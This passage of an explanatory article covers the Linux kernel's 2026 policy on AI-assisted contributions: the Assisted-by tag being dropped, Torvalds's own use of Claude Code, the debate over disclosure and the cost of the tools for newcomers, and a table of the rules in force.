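The public email archives still hold the cover letters, and a "Link:" line in a changelog can lead back to the discussion, so someone investigating one bug could often find out whether the contributor had mentioned an LLM. Finding every change that came with such a mention is much harder, because contributors can describe their tools in any words they like. The standard closing line that Ryabitsev suggested in 2025 would have made that search easier.

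The old tags remain, since the changelogs are permanent. Researchers can still compare bugs in the tagged changes with bugs in similar changes, but they will have no equivalent labels for patches after October 2026.

In September, Torvalds joked that AI was an easy thing to blame for the size of the second test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that could be used to check how much AI had contributed. A search would have taken minutes, but so many tags were missing that it would have given only a minimum figure.

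### How Torvalds was using AI

Only about four people at the Tokyo summit had said they used LLMs for coding. Ten months later, Torvalds told the Prague meeting that he was using them too. He had spent several months trying one on a separate project and had first used one on the kernel the week before. He had given it an old patch to revise, and after seeing the result he did not want to work without one.

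He gave the example of changing a function, after which the LLM could automatically find and correct every piece of code that calls it. He also ended each session with a couple of hours of clean-up, in which the LLM checked, for example, whether the comments matched the code.

But he said it had taken him six months to set up the tool so that it did not give bad responses. He considered an LLM a great tool for a competent developer who had made that effort. When others suggested that he publish his setup materials, he resisted, saying that each developer had to go through the process separately. Mason, by contrast, had published his review prompts, which allowed other developers to reuse and improve them.

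On October 13 Torvalds posted ten patches, made with Claude Code, to address a slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file at once. The New Stack, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that the assistant wrote the code, the tests and the first draft of the documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction. Torvalds ran the benchmarks himself. One artificial test ran 23 times faster, though he warned that "no real load" would improve that much.

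Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which processors act. They also raised concerns about how the kernel would reclaim memory. Torvalds handed further work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before. The series shows that an expert who directs the tool carefully still needs other people to review the result. One series can't show whether AI-assisted patches have more faults than others, and reviewers often find problems in hand-written patches too.

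### Torvalds's reply to Pinchart

In the discussion of Levin's patch, Pinchart objected to dropping the tag without a replacement. He argued that the project still needed to set clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors would ignore them.

Torvalds answered on October 13, the day he posted his own series. He wrote that he did not understand "this whole idiotic concept of 'don't use AI for X'". He sarcastically suggested that Pinchart also give up compilers and write in assembler, to prove that he understood what his programs did, and stop using a text editor, to prove that he could write a commit message without mistakes. "Do you not see how UTTERLY STUPID those kinds of rules would be?" Torvalds asked.

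He added that the project was not going to make "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'". He expected developers to do their best and understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used. He ended by saying the people he considered intelligent did not shy away from new and interesting tools.

Several headlines presented this as Torvalds calling a ban on AI "utterly stupid". That is a fair summary of his view, but opposing a ban is a poor answer to a request for disclosure, because a contributor can disclose a tool and still use it. In November 2025, Torvalds himself had wanted developers to mention their tools.

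His comparison also leaves out what reviewers have to read. A developer who uses a compiler sends the source code they wrote, and nobody reviews the compiler's output. A text editor records what the developer types. An LLM's output may be the patch itself, so a reviewer has more reason to ask where it came from. Torvalds's test of whether developers understand their code is sensible, but a reviewer often has to question the sender to apply it.

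### Newcomers and the cost of the tools

Torvalds also told the summit that it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute code. He said Kroah-Hartman and others had spent years teaching people how to contribute and should stop. Later in October he said the main problem with AI was people sending fixes for parts of the kernel they did not know, without understanding the consequences or planning to stay involved.

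Maintainers had reason to worry about AI slop. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer stepped down because slop was wasting too much time and too few people were available to deal with it. But judging by Levin's January figures, stricter entry rules would keep out many ordinary newcomers along with the people sending slop.

Corbet asked whether the cost of the tools might cut off bright new developers, since a free account could not run Torvalds's long clean-up pass. Torvalds replied that the project wanted only serious developers, and that being serious included having enough resources. In Tokyo, Khan had raised the same concern about unequal access.

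LPAR concluded from these remarks that Linux was becoming a corporate project in which contributors would need an employer to pay for their AI. That overstates the evidence, because no rule requires contributors to use an LLM, and Torvalds had worked on the kernel without one until that autumn. But volunteers who cannot afford the tools may find it harder to keep up with developers who can.

LPAR objected that dropping the tag would make the GPL harder to enforce, and that without it nobody could readily tell whether LLM-written code had caused a serious defect. The second objection is partly right, since the project has given up a quick way to check. But a missing tag could never rule out LLM-written code, because so many contributors left the tag out.

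The critic also mocked Torvalds's example of updating every call to a function. Ordinary programming tools have long been able to do this, and Coccinelle does it for kernel code, so the example is a weak argument for LLMs. The criticism doesn't apply to checking comments against code, which requires a tool that can interpret both.

In studies from earlier in 2026, more than four in five of the projects that had an AI policy allowed AI help with code. Posch, however, wrote that most open source projects had banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, and she described the kernel as an experiment in the opposite approach. The kernel was more unusual in withdrawing a disclosure tag it had already introduced than in allowing AI contributions.

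### The rules in force in December 2026

Most of the rules that shipped with Linux 7.0 still applied:

| Rule in April 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| Code must be compatible with version 2 of the GPL | In force |
| AI agents must not add a Signed-off-by tag | In force |
| The person who submits a patch must review all AI-generated code, sign off and take responsibility | In force |
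| Contributors should explain their use of a tool that created a meaningful amount of a patch | In force; maintainers suggest the cover letter |
| Contributors must understand and be able to defend what they send | In force |
| Maintainers may reject undefended work without detailed review | In force |
| Contributors should add an Assisted-by tag naming the AI tool and model | Shortened in August, dropped in October |

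Individual maintainers could also still refuse AI-assisted patches, as Kroah-Hartman had done for staging.

Dropping the tag removed the conflict between the two documents over minor help such as spelling corrections. Now only the tool guidelines determine when a contributor should disclose.

But new contributors are more likely to see a rule in *Submitting patches* than one in the guidelines. In July, someone replying to Layton's patch had recommended that *Submitting patches* mention the duty to disclose and link to the guidelines, even without the tag. The tag also had the practical advantage that an assistant that had read the rules could add it automatically, whereas a useful account in a cover letter of how a patch was checked has to come from the person who checked it.
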